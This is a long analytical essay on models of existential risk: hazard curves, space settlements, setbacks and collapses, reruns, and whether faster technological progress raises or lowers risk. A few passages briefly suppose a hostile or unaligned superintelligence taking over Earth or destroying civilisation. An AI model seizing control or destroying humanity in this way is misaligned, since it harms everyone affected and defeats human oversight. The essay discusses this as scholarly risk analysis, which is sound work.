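risk = a(1 − b)^(p − 1)

where a is the risk for a civilisation on one planet, p is the number of self-sustaining settlements, and b is the fraction by which each additional settlement reduces the risk. Arepo limits b to at most a half, and describes a half as complete independence between settlements. This is cautious. If two settlements each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.01%, whereas the formula gives 0.5%.

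For example, suppose a civilisation on one planet faces a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, each new settlement reduces that risk by 45%, and the civilisation adds one settlement per century. The cumulative hazard over unlimited time is 100 × 0.001/0.45 = 0.22, which gives an 80% chance of never going extinct. This result requires the number of settlements to keep growing, and Arepo thinks the Solar System has room for perhaps a couple of dozen. If growth stopped at 20, the risk would level off at a floor of about 1 in 86 million a year, which is low enough for a very long future.

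Thorstad doubts that settlements would help with the dangers that matter most. Ord estimates the total risk over the next century at one in six, but the natural risk at only 1 in 10,000. Settlements protect well against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be unlikely to spare a small colony on Mars. Settlements might help more against engineered pandemics, because deaths on Earth could warn a colony before an infected ship arrived, and airlocks would make it hard for a disease to spread through a town. Thorstad replies that pessimists fear more exotic attacks, such as a virus that infects everyone silently before it becomes deadly. Thorstad accepts that distance might protect a civilisation spread over many star systems, but expects spreading that far to take many millennia, which would make the time of perils long.

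Arepo accepts a version of this objection. If an unaligned AI could always destroy a civilisation of any size, or if someone could always trigger an event that destroyed the universe, then adding settlements would not prevent eventual extinction. In the formula, such a danger is a constant added at the end. A constant of 1 in 100,000 a year would limit the expected future to about 100,000 years, even with a million settlements.

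#### Keeping the risk down

Ord stresses that humanity must reduce the risk and then keep it low, and that people who work on existential risk often neglect the second task. One of Ord's proposals is a constitution for humanity that commits each generation to a shrinking share of a finite risk budget. The budget is a limit on the cumulative hazard, such as the 10% total in Ord's example of a risk that shrinks by a tenth each century. The proposal describes what success would require, but it does not explain why later generations would keep to their share, even though a single century that added another 10% would double the total.

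#### World governance

Jebari and Adler offer a political reason why the risk might fall. A world system of governance, anything from a world state to a dense union of countries, would make wars between great powers less likely and end the arms races that lead those powers to take risks in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, had a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Common institutions would also help countries share vaccines in a pandemic and trust one another with an asteroid deflection system that could double as a weapon.

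Thorstad had argued that global unity would be insufficient because the largest countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that this overlooks how unity would work, which is by ending rivalry. Two rivals may build dangerous weapons even if both care a great deal about survival, because neither can risk falling behind. Unity would remove that pressure even if no one cared more about survival than before. In an S-curve model, this would lower the ceilings of the harmful curves.

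The timing is less certain. The political scientist Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. Jebari and Adler also point to the growth of world trade, from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But trade collapsed between the world wars, and the realist John Mearsheimer argues that international institutions mainly serve powerful states and cannot end their rivalry.

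World governance might also conflict with settling other planets. Daniel Deudney, another theorist Jebari and Adler discuss, expects joint control of the most destructive weapons to be stable at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Independent settlements would end that condition. Greater independence would make them better protection against a shared disaster, but they could also become rivals more easily.

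Jebari and Adler claim their argument shows only that the centuries and perhaps millennia after the perils are likely to be survivable, not that humanity could last a billion years. In Thorstad's model, surviving that long would not be enough to make reducing risk now enormously valuable. If two centuries of perils were followed by 50 safe centuries and then extinction, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.8v. For the value to be larger, the safe period would have to last much longer, for example because humanity used those centuries to develop other protections.

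## What happens to the curves after a setback or a collapse?

In Arepo's calculator, a setback moves a civilisation back along its curves, so it goes through some dangerous years again. A collapse sends it back to the start and stretches the curves, so progress is slower the next time. Neither changes the curves' ceilings. Under the default settings, repeated setbacks often keep technology below the level at which escape becomes more likely than harm, and each collapse makes the next escape less likely.

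### How large is a setback?

By default, a civilisation in the time of perils has a 5.7% chance each year of losing some progress years, which means one setback every 17 or 18 years on average. This chance is the same at every level of technology. Arepo was unsure how to model the size of the loss, and wrote three rules for it, all of which make small losses likelier than large ones:

- Exponential: each extra year of loss divides the chance by a fixed number, 1.4 by default.
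- Linear: the chance falls in a straight line as the loss grows, all the way back to the start of the perils.
- Mean: the average of the other two, which is the default.

The table applies each rule to a setback in progress year 71. The figures assume that the smallest setback costs one year.

| Rule | Costs 2 years or less | Costs 10 years or more | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 49% | 5% | 3.5 years |
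| Linear | 6% | 76% | 24 years |
| Mean | 27% | 41% | 14 years |

Arepo calls the exponential rule implausibly optimistic because it makes losing more than a few years of progress far less likely than a complete collapse. Under this rule, the yearly chance of losing 50 years or more is about 4 in a billion, whereas the default hazard of collapse is 0.26%. It is hard to see why a war would be far more likely to end industrial civilisation than to set it back by half a century.

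The linear rule errs in the opposite direction. It implies many losses of several years' progress, but since 1945 world economic output has almost never fallen to its level of more than two years earlier. Arepo admits that economic output is only a rough guide to technology. A recession closes factories without destroying the knowledge of how to run them, so losses of technology have probably been even rarer than falls in output.

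The mean rule corrects only half of this fault, since nearly three quarters of the setbacks under it still erase more than two years of progress. The default rule fits the past badly. By a rough calculation, a civilisation that started in 1945 under this rule would need more than 130 years on average to reach progress year 71, which humanity reached in 79. Arepo defends the rule by saying that we know very little about how far a civilisation might unravel after a fairly minor shock. That is a good reason to allow for some large losses, but the default makes them very common.

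### Why many setbacks cost far more than one

Arepo ran the pessimistic inputs with the present moved back by 10 or 20 progress years to roughly model a great-power war without nuclear weapons. The chance of becoming interstellar fell from 0.384 to 0.376 after a 10-year loss and to 0.371 after a 20-year loss. These drops are 1.9% and 3.4% of the loss from extinction. Arepo also modeled a world without the Covid pandemic by adding one progress year and speeding up all progress by 0.5%. The chance of success rose by only 0.0013.

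A single ten-year setback lowers the chance of success only slightly because it adds only a short period of danger. Ten more years at a hazard of about 0.25% per year would harm 2.5% of paths, and most of those would fall back to industrial technology, from which they could still recover. This would lower the chance of success by about 0.0035. The published loss is twice as large because further setbacks interrupt the recovery, so regaining ten lost years takes 25 to 30 years on average under the mean rule. Losing a second ten years lowers the chance of success by less than losing the first, because a civilisation at a lower level faces smaller hazards and has less progress to lose.

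The damage from repeated setbacks grows as technology advances. In progress year 87, the average setback sets technology back nearly 17 years. With a 5.7% chance of a setback that year, the average loss is about 0.95 years per year, which cancels the average gain of 0.94. Technology tends to rise below that level and fall above it. But escape becomes more likely than harm only in year 101, so a civilisation needs an unusually long run without a large setback to get well past that point. This explains why only about 45% of paths seem to escape first in the full calculation, compared with 69% without setbacks.

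The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of rule, as Arepo warned. Under the exponential rule alone, setbacks would erase about 0.2 years of progress per year, and technology would still advance at roughly three quarters of its normal speed.

### Why a rerun takes longer

A civilisation that recovers from a collapse enters its next time of perils at progress year zero. By default, each collapse multiplies the horizontal scale C of every perils curve by 3.5, so after k collapses the scale is C × 3.5^k. In the current perils, the escape curve takes 156 progress years from its start to reach half its ceiling. After one collapse it takes about 546, and after two about 1,900.

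Rebuilding after a collapse is harder because each civilisation uses the easiest resources first. Arepo illustrates this with a civilisation that lives on the fruit of a huge apple tree. It picks the lowest apples first and builds longer ladders as it goes. If it collapses and loses its ladders, its successors must start again with only the high apples left.

In the same 2025 essay, Arepo adds this effect to the formula (1 − r)^N, where r is the yearly risk of collapse and N the length of the perils in years. Each collapse multiplies N by a number that Arepo calls friction. The chance that the kth civilisation gets through is

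(1 − r)^(N × friction^(k − 1))

Friction multiplies the cumulative hazard because the civilisation spends longer under the same yearly danger. With N at 155 years and r at 0.3%, a first civilisation has a 63% chance of getting through the period. With a friction of 3.5, the next would need about 540 years and have a 20% chance. The table gives the second civilisation's chances for the values of friction that Arepo considered.

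| Yearly risk of collapse | No friction | Friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 80% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 63% | 52% | 16% | almost 0 |
| 1.6% | 8% | 3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

On some of these assumptions, a collapse would be nearly as bad as extinction. For example, if the perils last 120 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 96% chance of getting through the 40 years that remained in 2025. With a friction of 16, the next civilisation would have a 15% chance. A collapse would then be 84% as bad as extinction.

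### What stretching does to the curves

Stretched curves are more complicated because a longer stay also gives a civilisation more years to escape. The chance of escaping first would not change if the stretch reduced every hazard by the same factor, but early on it reduces sharper hazards more. Near its start, a hazard is roughly proportional to (years since the start/C)^A, where A is the sharpness. Multiplying C by 3.5 therefore divides the early chance of escape, which has a sharpness of 1.5, by about 6.5. It divides the early hazard of a fall to industrial technology by about 3, and that of a fall to preindustrial technology by less than 2.

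The table shows the hazards in progress year 100 of each time of perils, calculated from the default parameters with background risk included. The last column gives Arepo's published chance of eventually becoming interstellar, counted from the present for the current time of perils and from the beginning for each rerun.

| Time of perils | Escape per year | Harm per year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
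| Current | 0.33% | 0.35% | 0.38 |
| First rerun | 0.049% | 0.14% | 0.25 |
| Second rerun | 0.0073% | 0.057% | 0.12 |
| Third rerun | 0.0011% | 0.028% | 0.04 |
| Fourth rerun | 0.0002% | 0.017% | 0.01 |

Each year of a rerun is safer than the same progress year today, but escape is so much less likely that harm usually comes first. Without setbacks, a civilisation could wait until its escape curve had risen, and a first rerun would have a little over a 60% chance of ending in escape, about the same as the current perils had from their beginning. This is partly because the calculator stretches the scales but not the starting years, so the escape curve still begins in year 70. Setbacks remove most of this advantage. Their size depends on progress years and does not change after a collapse, so they keep pulling technology back towards progress years in the high eighties, however slowly the escape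 curve is rising.

By contrast, a civilisation that becomes multiplanetary in a later run is almost as likely to succeed as one that does so in the current run. The chance falls only from 0.57 in the current run to 0.51 in the fourth rerun, because Arepo assumes that a shortage of resources on Earth matters little once a civilisation is multiplanetary. Nearly all of the decline in the table therefore comes from the lower chance of becoming multiplanetary.

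Stretching every curve by the same factor of 3.5 is a simplification, and users may have good reason to vary the factor, which the calculator lets them set separately for each curve. Rockets need a lot of energy and metal, while a dangerous pathogen might need little of either. Arepo describes a future civilisation that could have destructive biotechnology for thousands of years before it could return to the Moon. In that case the harmful curves should stretch less than the escape curve, and the prospects would be worse than with the defaults. On the other hand, old blueprints might help more with useful technologies than with destructive ones. In some of Arepo's simulations, prospects improved slightly in a second or third time of perils.

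### A rerun model without curves

In Arepo's simpler model, all later times of perils share one set of chances. In an even simpler model that MacAskill published in 2025, every run is the same, including the current one. He coined the term "Sisyphus risk" for the extra existential risk from having to go through the perils again. He is concerned about a catastrophe that follows the successful development of superintelligent AI but sets technology back by at least a century. The survivors would eventually have to develop advanced AI again and make it safe again.

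Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe in one run, and q the chance of a collapse if the civilisation survives that danger. For simplicity, treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Each run can then end in three ways:

- extinction, with probability p
- collapse followed by a rerun, with probability (1 − p)q
- lasting safety, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)

Let E be the chance of eventual extinction. A civilisation that begins a rerun is back where it started, so its chance of eventual extinction is again E. Therefore

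E = p + (1 − p)q × E

and moving the last term to the left gives

E = p/(1 − (1 − p)q)

MacAskill takes p = 0.17 from Ord's estimate of one in six and assumes q = 0.1. Then (1 − p)q is 0.083, and E is 0.17/0.917, or about 18.5%. Allowing only one rerun gives 0.17 + 0.083 × 0.17, or about 18.4%, so later reruns add only about 0.1 percentage points. They matter more when collapse is more likely, and if q were 0.5, E would be about 29%.

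For some dangers, the indirect risk exceeds the direct one. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a collapse after the development of superintelligence, and a 10% existential risk in the rerun. Together these add 0.5 percentage points of indirect risk, which makes the total six times the direct risk. But preventing extinction usually does more good per percentage point. At p = 0.17 and q = 0.1, lowering q by one point reduces E about 16% as much as lowering p by one point.

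#### What each model holds fixed

MacAskill holds the chances per run fixed, so a civilisation's prospects are the same after ten collapses as after none. Arepo holds the ceilings on the chances per year fixed and lets the runs grow longer, so prospects get worse with each collapse. Suppose that 3% of runs in MacAskill's model end in extinction and that half of the surviving civilisations collapse, which is close to what the default curves imply for the current perils. Only 6% of civilisations would eventually go extinct, and the other 94% would escape after enough attempts. Arepo's pessimism about reruns therefore requires both frequent collapses and prospects that worsen with each one.

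The models also place collapse at different times. In MacAskill's model, it comes after civilisation has survived the main danger, so humanity would face that danger again as it redeveloped. If a collapse came before advanced AI, humanity might face the danger from AI only once, though later. In Arepo's model, collapses mostly come before humanity leaves the time of perils, and they do harm by making the climb slower and longer.

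MacAskill defines a collapse as a loss of at least 100 years, but one reader suggested that losing even ten could mean repeating much of the time of perils. Another agreed that shorter losses could matter, because what matters is whether civilisation falls back below the critical stage. Arepo's progress years already allow for such losses.

Another objection is that surviving one run is evidence about the next. If making AI safe is either easy or impossible, a civilisation that has done it once knows that it is easy, so a rerun adds no risk from AI. MacAskill accepted this point. The formula fits dangers that depend on luck each time, as engineered pandemics probably do, better than dangers that depend on an unknown fact, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. The same reasoning makes Arepo's later reruns look worse, because three collapses in a row would suggest that the chance of collapse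 is high.

MacAskill also considers reruns that are more dangerous than the first run. If the risk from AI is 5% now but 20% in a rerun, a 10% chance of collapse adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. He thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, so a new attempt would probably go worse.

### Would recovery be harder or easier?

In an earlier post, *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo guessed that a catastrophe short of extinction could be about as bad as extinction, for example by starting a vicious cycle of declining energy. Arepo's 2025 essay gives more detail on why resources would decline. Burned fuel is gone, farming washes phosphorus into the sea, and refined metal corrodes or is lost in recycling. If a civilisation reused its metal once a decade and lost 5% each time, half would be gone in about 130 years.

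Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that later civilisations might advance as easily as ours did, or more easily, because we have left so much refined material on the ground. Arepo accepts that this would help but expects the benefit to be small, because collecting scrap across hundreds of miles takes more effort than working a single mine, and much of the metal might corrode within 500 years. This reply is stronger for later reruns than for the first. If survivors returned to industry within a century or two, they could use most of the scrap, and a stretch of 3.5 could then be too high.

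Leftover knowledge might also speed up a rerun. MacAskill doubts that much knowledge of how to make AI safe would survive, because most of it is on drives that decay without power or in the heads of a few specialists. Readers replied that people can copy files easily, and that a recovering society would have strong economic reasons to study its predecessor. One reader added that which knowledge survives matters more than how much, because a society that recovered the methods for building powerful AI but not those for making it safe could be worse off than one that recovered neither.

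Regaining today's technology is also different from going beyond it. MacAskill puts the chance of regaining it after a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people at well over 95%. Arepo could accept that figure and still expect the survivors' descendants to have great difficulty settling other worlds. A reader of the essay objected that the apple tree parable illustrates only the difficulty of regaining technology, since a civilisation that has rebuilt its tall ladders is back where it was. Arepo conceded that the parable needs work. A collapse could still make it harder to go beyond today's technology if escape requires far more energy and metal than today's economy uses, but nobody has shown how large that effect would be.

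#### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, the reader who put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, doubts that these questions matter much. Grilo thinks a permanent collapse without advanced AI is also extremely unlikely, so the chance of several catastrophes in a row is negligible. Even extinction might not be final, since another intelligent species could evolve. Grilo assumed this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the dinosaurs went extinct, and that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. On these assumptions, the chance that no such species appears in time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

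Arepo replied that the Earth may stay habitable for intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. In Grilo's formula, this raises the chance of failure to between 2% and 47%. Intelligence might also have been an evolutionary accident, and a new species could face its own cycle of collapses with fewer resources. The 132 million years come from a single case, and only a species that had evolved intelligence could make the calculation. The estimate of 0.05% is therefore much too confident.

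Grilo's doubts about the likelihood of collapse are harder to answer. Arepo points out that even if direct extinction is unlikely, a collapse could still leave civilisation exposed to natural dangers for millennia or trap it in a long time of perils. But the reruns affect today's prospects only in proportion to the chance that the current civilisation collapses. If that chance were 1% instead of roughly 50%, even a collapse as bad as extinction would lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point.

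## Does danger depend on the level of technology or on the pace of change?

Every hazard curve so far has depended on how advanced a civilisation's technology is. On that assumption, faster progress in all fields at once improves the odds of reaching safety, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. But some dangers, which may include advanced AI, come from the change itself, such as the first use of an untested invention. Faster progress makes those dangers arrive sooner without removing them, and it can make them worse.

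The distinction between state risks and transition risks appears to come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as a civilisation stays in a given condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from making a change, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the EA Forum, gives natural disasters as typical state risks and AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk. The page's inference that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of that risk is human-made, seems too quick, since nuclear weapons are human-made but remain dangerous for as long as governments keep them.

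### Two hazards from one logistic curve

Let y be the level of technology as a fraction of its ceiling, and let it rise along a logistic curve with steepness k. If danger depends on the level, then

hazard = a × y

where a is the highest yearly hazard. This is also an S-curve. It climbs with technology and then stays close to a, so the cumulative hazard keeps growing by about a every year.

If danger depends on the pace of advance, the hazard is proportional to the slope of the curve:

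hazard = b × dy/dt = b k y (1 − y)

The product y(1 − y) is close to zero at both ends of the climb and largest halfway up. The hazard is therefore a hump, with a peak of bk/4. Adding up the slope over time gives the total rise in y, so

cumulative hazard = b × (level at the end − level at the start)

A complete climb from 0 to 1 has a cumulative hazard of b, regardless of the steepness k. Doubling k makes the hump in the hazard rate twice as high and half as wide.

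The table compares the two hazards for k = 0.1 and a midpoint in year 50. With a = 0.5% and b = 0.2, both have the same maximum.

| Year | Hazard from level | Hazard from pace | Survival so far (level) | Survival so far (pace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.013% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.14% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 97% | 91% |
| 75 | 0.46% | 0.14% | 88% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.013% | 78% | 82% |
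| 300 | 0.50% | almost 0 | 29% | 82% |

The pace hazard does more damage in the first half of the climb, but it has almost vanished by year 100, which ends the time of perils. A hazard that depends on the level of technology does not fade by itself, so the modeller has to add a way out, as Arepo does with the escape curve.

The time of perils ends after the hump in risk only if technology levels off. If a new S-curve starts whenever an old one flattens, as has often happened, each new curve brings another hump. The danger then ends only if later technologies are less risky to introduce than earlier ones.

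### Why faster progress can reduce state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examined how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Their simplest model has no policy and no collapses. The hazard δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. They then add up the danger by level instead of by date:

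cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Dividing an increase in technology by the speed of progress, dA/dt, gives the time it takes. For example, suppose the hazard is 0.4% per calendar year throughout ten progress years of technology. A civilisation moving at normal speed takes ten calendar years to pass through them, which adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard. At double speed it takes five, which adds 0.02.

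A temporary acceleration thus removes a section of the hazard curve. It may also make the hazard rise sooner, so people living at the time may think that faster progress has made the world less safe. In this model they would be wrong about the long run if the cumulative hazard is finite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without the acceleration.

A permanent acceleration can make the total hazard over all time finite when it would otherwise be infinite. If the hazard per century is 0.2/(1 + A) and A grows by one each century, the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. If 1 + A instead grows exponentially, as e^t after t centuries, the total is 0.2 and the chance of surviving forever is 82%.

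Stopping progress altogether fixes the yearly risk at its present level for good. Even a return to a safer past would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

#### What this means for Arepo's curves

Arepo's harmful curves never fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not apply to them directly. But the same reasoning works once escape is possible. To test this, we can repeat the earlier race between harm and escape at different speeds, again without setbacks or background risk. At normal speed, 69% of paths escape first. If all technology advanced twice as fast from progress year 71 onwards, the share would rise to about 76%, and at half speed it would fall to about 60%.

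Doubling the speed would reduce the danger only in the long run. Over the next 20 calendar years, it would raise the chance of harm from 5.6% to about 6.1%, because civilisation would reach the more dangerous levels sooner. This would be a reason to slow down only for someone who cared about those 20 years and not about the eventual outcome.

### When acceleration backfires

Faster progress helps in these calculations only because further advances eventually bring safety. The simplest model assumes this without justification. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has raised the risk so far, speeding it up means acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

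The acceleration must also be balanced, meaning that it speeds up everything that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the problem with a hazard of A/(1 + t)², where the division represents safety measures that improve with the calendar and do not speed up with technology. Multiply this hazard by 0.1 to get realistic sizes, and let A grow as (1 + t)^k. The cumulative hazard is then 0.1/(1 − k) for any k below 1:

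- At k = 0.5 it is 0.2, and the chance of permanent survival is 82%.
- At k = 0.8 it is 0.5, and the chance is 61%.
- At k = 1 or more it is infinite, and the chance is zero.

Treaties and public institutions could plausibly behave like these safety measures, because faster laboratory research does not speed up negotiations. Research on AI safety might have the same problem. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, considers the argument that slower growth would give safety researchers more time. It replies that this assumes growth speeds up dangerous work more than safety work, which seems doubtful, partly because the money for safety research seems to come from richer people. But it adds that AI development may be easier to do in parallel than safety research, which could overturn that reply.

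Arepo's run with faster harmful technologies, which lowered the chance of success, is another unbalanced case.

### When the change itself is dangerous

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two examples of transition risk: a frontier virology laboratory, and building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. They model such dangers by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). This number describes what happens when experiments take place at the same time instead of one after another:

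- If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed makes no difference to the total.
- If ζ is above 1, simultaneous experiments are more dangerous, for example because nobody has time to learn from the last one.
- If ζ is below 1, they are less dangerous.

In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, ζ equals 1. If each doubling of technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten doublings carry a total risk of about 9.6% whether they take 50 years or 500, so slowing down would not reduce the risk. Stopping after five doublings would avoid nearly half of it.

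Real civilisations face both kinds of risk. Suppose safety is 100 progress years away, state risk averages 0.2% a year until then, and transition risk adds 0.1% a year at normal speed. The table gives the cumulative hazard before reaching safety at different speeds.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk, ζ = 1 | Total, ζ = 1 | Transition risk, ζ = 2 | Total, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
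| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

With ζ = 1, faster progress is always safer, because it reduces the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. With ζ = 2, total risk is lowest at about 1.4 times normal speed. If the transition risk were four times as large, the best speed would be 0.7 times normal, so slowing down would reduce total risk.

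The 2024 version of the paper emphasises that acceleration typically lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. In the latest version, from December, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) focus instead on the best speed, meaning the one with the lowest risk, and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". A society can have both faster growth and less risk only until it reaches that speed. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, transition risk can make the best speed finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero. The passage does not support 2PM's treatment of the paper as a general case against slowing down, since a world already moving faster than its best speed would be safer if it slowed down.

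The 2024 version also considers how governments might respond. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so a sensible government would spend more on safety that year. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk in the model even when ζ is quite high, up to 5 with the numbers in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation. But in the model, one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, but each extra laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overemphasises this effect.

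### A hazard that falls because people get richer

Arepo assumes the shape of each hazard curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead derive a rise and fall in hazard from how a society divides its resources between consumption and safety. They call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air. Aschenbrenner (2019) had proposed such a curve in a preliminary draft with the same title as their paper.

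In the 2024 model, technology A sets the most that society could consume, and society chooses the fraction x that it does consume. The rest pays for safety, either directly or through bans on risky but profitable methods of production. The hazard is

hazard = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard, and consuming a smaller fraction lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make four main assumptions:

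- With x fixed, the hazard grows with technology (α is above zero).
- Safety spending has diminishing returns (β is above 1).
- A richer society can keep its old level of consumption, spend all its extra resources on safety and end up safer than before (β is greater than α).
- A planner chooses x to maximise expected welfare, giving less weight to later years.

Another parameter, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, one more unit is worth an eighth as much to someone who consumes four times as much.

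A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because it badly needs the consumption and has a less valuable future to protect. The hazard therefore rises with technology. Eventually safety becomes worth buying, and from then on the planner balances the benefit of 1% more consumption against the danger it brings. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is total consumption, and the danger is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. When γ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a limit while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the hazard must shrink too. At γ = 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples.

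Survival depends on γ being above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative hazard finite. Below 1, it levels off at a positive value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support values above 1, but those studies concern ordinary decisions about income and saving, not extinction.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% around 2049 and then declines, eventually by about 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. They chose the numbers to produce today's hazard and a peak around 2049, so these dates are not predictions.

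The simulation also requires enormous sacrifices. Once safety spending begins, the fraction consumed falls by at least 1.2% a year, so after a century society would consume at most about 30% of what it could. Consumption would still grow, because technology grows faster than this fraction falls. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the relevant spending, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures that also serve other purposes. Even with those included, actual spending is far below what the simulation requires.

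#### Thorstad's objection

According to a *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's earlier model the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of a danger that comes mainly from technology. For example, consuming less would not necessarily make a society safer from an engineered pathogen.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that the hazard in the earlier model depended on consumption and on a stock of "safety goods". In the newer model, it depends on technology and on the fraction of potential consumption that society gives up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism.

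It answers the objection as stated, but the underlying doubt remains. Since x equals C/A, the hazard equals c × A^(α−β) × C^β, so with consumption fixed, better technology makes the world safer whenever β is greater than α. The model therefore assumes that money can always buy enough protection to outpace new dangers. Someone who thinks that a few people with cheap equipment could defeat any affordable defence would reject that assumption. Without it, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

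The other difficulty is that the model assumes a planner who sets policy optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. The model gives a good reason to expect richer societies to want more safety, but it is much less informative about whether rival governments will provide it in time.

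A Kuznets curve would also change Arepo's race. Harm would become less likely in later decades even if a civilisation stayed on one planet, so it could still have a long future. Arepo's harmful curves have ceilings, whereas the hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula grows without limit if society spends nothing on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* tries a more cautious version, closer to Arepo's approach, in which the hazard rises with consumption but stays below a fixed maximum.

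### Advanced AI as a one-time danger

Arepo expects the danger from artificial general intelligence to come soon after the technology arrives, and a curve of yearly risk that stays near its ceiling represents this badly. Suppose the arrival of such AI brings a single 10% chance of extinction. A constant hazard of 0.21% a year would give the same total over 50 years. But if the time of perils lasted 200 years, that hazard would give a total of 34%, even though the civilisation had faced the danger only once.

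A hump is more suitable. If nobody knows when the technology will arrive, the chance that it has arrived by a given year might rise along an S-curve from zero to one. The chance that it arrives in that particular year is the curve's slope. Multiplying the slope by 10% gives a hump whose total area is 10%. At k = 0.1, the extra danger peaks at 0.25% a year.

Even a hump would not work perfectly in Arepo's calculator, because a progress year does not show whether a civilisation has already survived the arrival of AI. A setback from just after the hump to just before it would expose the civilisation to the whole danger again. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* therefore proposes separate sets of states for before and after artificial general intelligence. The risk of extinction from AI would be much lower in all the later states. The chance of moving directly from a time of perils to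 lasting security would be close to zero, since Arepo thinks only a benevolent AI could make that possible.

Until someone builds that version, Arepo suggests four workarounds, which users can combine:

- Raise the extinction risk in the middle and later part of the current time of perils only.
- Raise the extinction risk at the start of the multiplanetary state, in case AI arrives after the first settlements.
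- Run the calculator with and without extra extinction risk in those periods, and attribute a suitable share of the difference to AI.
- Change the code so that the extra risk in the multiplanetary state applies only to the current civilisation, not to those that follow a collapse.

The first and last of these stop later civilisations from facing the extra risk, but none of them lets the program record that the danger has passed. They are adequate for a rough estimate if setbacks are small.

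AI might be a lasting danger rather than a one-time one. If it becomes a tool that people can use as a weapon, the danger would persist like that of nuclear weapons. Arepo also points out that a friendly AI might fail to stop someone from building a hostile one later. Humanity would then need another AI that could prevent this, or a hostile AI would eventually destroy humanity.

#### Is it worth waiting?

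If AI is mainly a transition risk, delay helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer, and state risks accumulate in the meantime. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he considers the state risks before AI low compared with the transition risk from AI, and this is a major reason he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable.

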